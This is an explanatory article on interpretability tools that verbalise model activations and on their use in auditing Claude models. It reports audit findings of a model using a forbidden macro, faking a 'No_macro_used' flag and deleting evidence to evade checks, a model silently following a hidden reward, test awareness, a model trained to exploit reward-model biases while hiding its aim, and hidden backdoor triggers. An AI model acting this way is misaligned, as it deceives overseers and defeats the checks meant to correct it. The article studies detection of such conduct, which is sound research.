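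That result could have come from simply pushing the model towards the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. Neither word refers to odd or even numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

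### What the audits found

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other languages.

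The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The verbaliser could not have identified the faulty data by itself, but it gave the researchers something specific to look for. To prove that these examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to retrain the model without them, as Xiao and Aranguri did with the preference data for OLMo 2.

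In another case, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result, rather than deliberately concealing the conflict. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output, supported this account. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Because the graph doesn't use the verbaliser, it is a reasonably independent check of the calculation, though not of the model's motive.

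The model's motives were harder to establish in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, the model used a macro despite an instruction not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes the NLA's output, which described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence, the verbaliser produced "cleanup to avoid detection". Representations of concealment were also active.

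The false variable and the deleted code are in the transcripts, so the verbaliser is needed largely as evidence of intent, not of the misconduct itself. According to Transformer, these cases seem to come only from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by improper means rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

### Does the model treat the test as a test?

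Developers also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

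The percentages mean little by themselves because the rule flags a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions indicates that the model is aware of being tested, which magnifies small error rates. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated this awareness, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The rule can also miss awareness that appears at only a few tokens. On a blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being tested.

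The researchers therefore relied on comparisons. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. But this changes the text as well as how the model represents it, so a verbaliser that only recognised exam-like wording would produce the same result. Steering is a better test because the prompt stays the same. Subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness lowered the measure, and adding the direction raised it. The increase is less informative, since the NLA may have just read the direction that the researchers had inserted.

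### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether NLAs could help an automated auditor find a hidden aim. They used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Its pretraining data included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Later training taught it to act on 47 of them while hiding why.

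The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the NLA, without access to the training data, sometimes succeeded. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found an NLA description that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on the same generic data did not reliably help, as they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the quirks.

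The advantage had limits. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further help. Agents with NLAs also didn't find significantly more separate quirks. Descriptions from a later-layer NLA mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

It is also unclear whether the successful descriptions came entirely from the activations or partly from the verbaliser's own weights. The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained what the target had learned from them. It may have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and added the rest from its weights. The descriptions would help an auditor either way. Researchers could test where they came from by giving the same verbaliser activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5.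 If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the idea would be coming from the verbaliser.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

Li and colleagues tested this kind of confusion in Patchscopes and in verbalisers trained on LatentQA. They used questions about facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations:

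| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. A verbaliser that learned something extra from the activations should have beaten the baseline, but neither method did on average. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the recovered text also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the prompt for a verbaliser to reconstruct it and answer from general knowledge.

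This shows only that these benchmarks can't rule out the possibility that verbalisers work that way. Li and colleagues tested this more directly with a controlled task in which the verbaliser and the target model had different factual information. When the verbaliser had information that the target lacked, it tended to use that information in its answers.

A verbaliser, the model that describes activations in words, could seriously distort a study of training if it answers from its own knowledge instead of from the activation. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model that a fictional Alice comes from Peru, and a researcher uses the fine-tuned model as the verbaliser for both checkpoints. Given the base model's activation at "Alice", the verbaliser may answer "Peru", and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the base model already knew. Using the base model as the verbaliser is safer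 because it can't supply a fact it never learned.

Comparing checkpoints also has an advantage over studying one model, because both checkpoints can process the same text. If the same verbaliser then describes their activations differently over repeated samples, the difference can't come from the text alone, though it could still come from a rotation of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they have not studied this carefully.

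Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites Jakkli and colleagues (2026) for evidence that oracles hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that their answers are faithful to the activation. It proposes using better conversational data, including text that the target model wrote, and activations from several layers and positions at once. These changes may make the answers more accurate, but more activations make it easier to reconstruct the prompt, so the text-only baseline is still necessary.

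Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are less vulnerable to the objection. Their verbaliser gets no question that could hint at which answer would sound plausible. In oracles they trained themselves, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. They also point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full. The first argument is convincing for the Russian case, since nobody had suggested Russian to the verbaliser. The second is weaker, because a short summary of the prompt may be enough for a capable model to guess well.

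Some doubts apply even to an accurate verbaliser. The blog post *The Story So Far* notes that checking a model for deception with a copy of itself has an obvious weakness. It adds that training a model until the verbaliser stops reporting problems could teach the model to hide the same behaviour in activations the verbaliser can't interpret.

### The laboratories change their aims

Verbalisers suit the largest interpretability teams' current approach to research. These teams now value tools that help with practical problems, even if nobody fully understands how the tools work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, partly because of disappointing results with SAEs. The team now prefers projects with a proxy task, a measurable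 stand-in for the safety problem the researchers want to solve. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The post still allows for projects driven by curiosity, but recommends giving them a time limit and validating the results on a proxy task.

In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. By the team's standard, an NLA would have to do better than a probe or a follow-up question to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that either might also detect evaluation awareness. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question partly because a deceptive model could lie when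 answering.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

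The first has become more urgent because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second comes from real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computer systems, after which investigators wanted to know what had led the model to act.

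*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this change, arguing that a field judged by its results on practical tasks will keep any method that beats simpler ones, whether or not it explains anything. It gives NLAs as an example, because a researcher can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning it is supposed to monitor. The language-switching case shows that an unreliable tool can still lead to a finding that others can verify. The criticism is stronger for continuous monitoring, where there may be no time to investigate each alarm and no sign of the cases the tool missed.

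A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends research with no planned application, arguing that the uses of the most important discoveries are almost impossible to predict. The commenter asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its expected effects within ten years. This is a fair point about basic science, but it doesn't show that full reverse-engineering is the basic science most likely to succeed.

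Verbalisers may be unable to express some of what a model computes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a hidden trigger might not be able to describe it in words, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. NLAs also don't reveal the algorithm a model uses, which researchers had to know to calculate restricted loss, the measure of hidden progress in grokking. To rule out a hidden trigger in a large model, researchers would probably need a similarly complete account of the computations that could activate it, and no current method can provide one.
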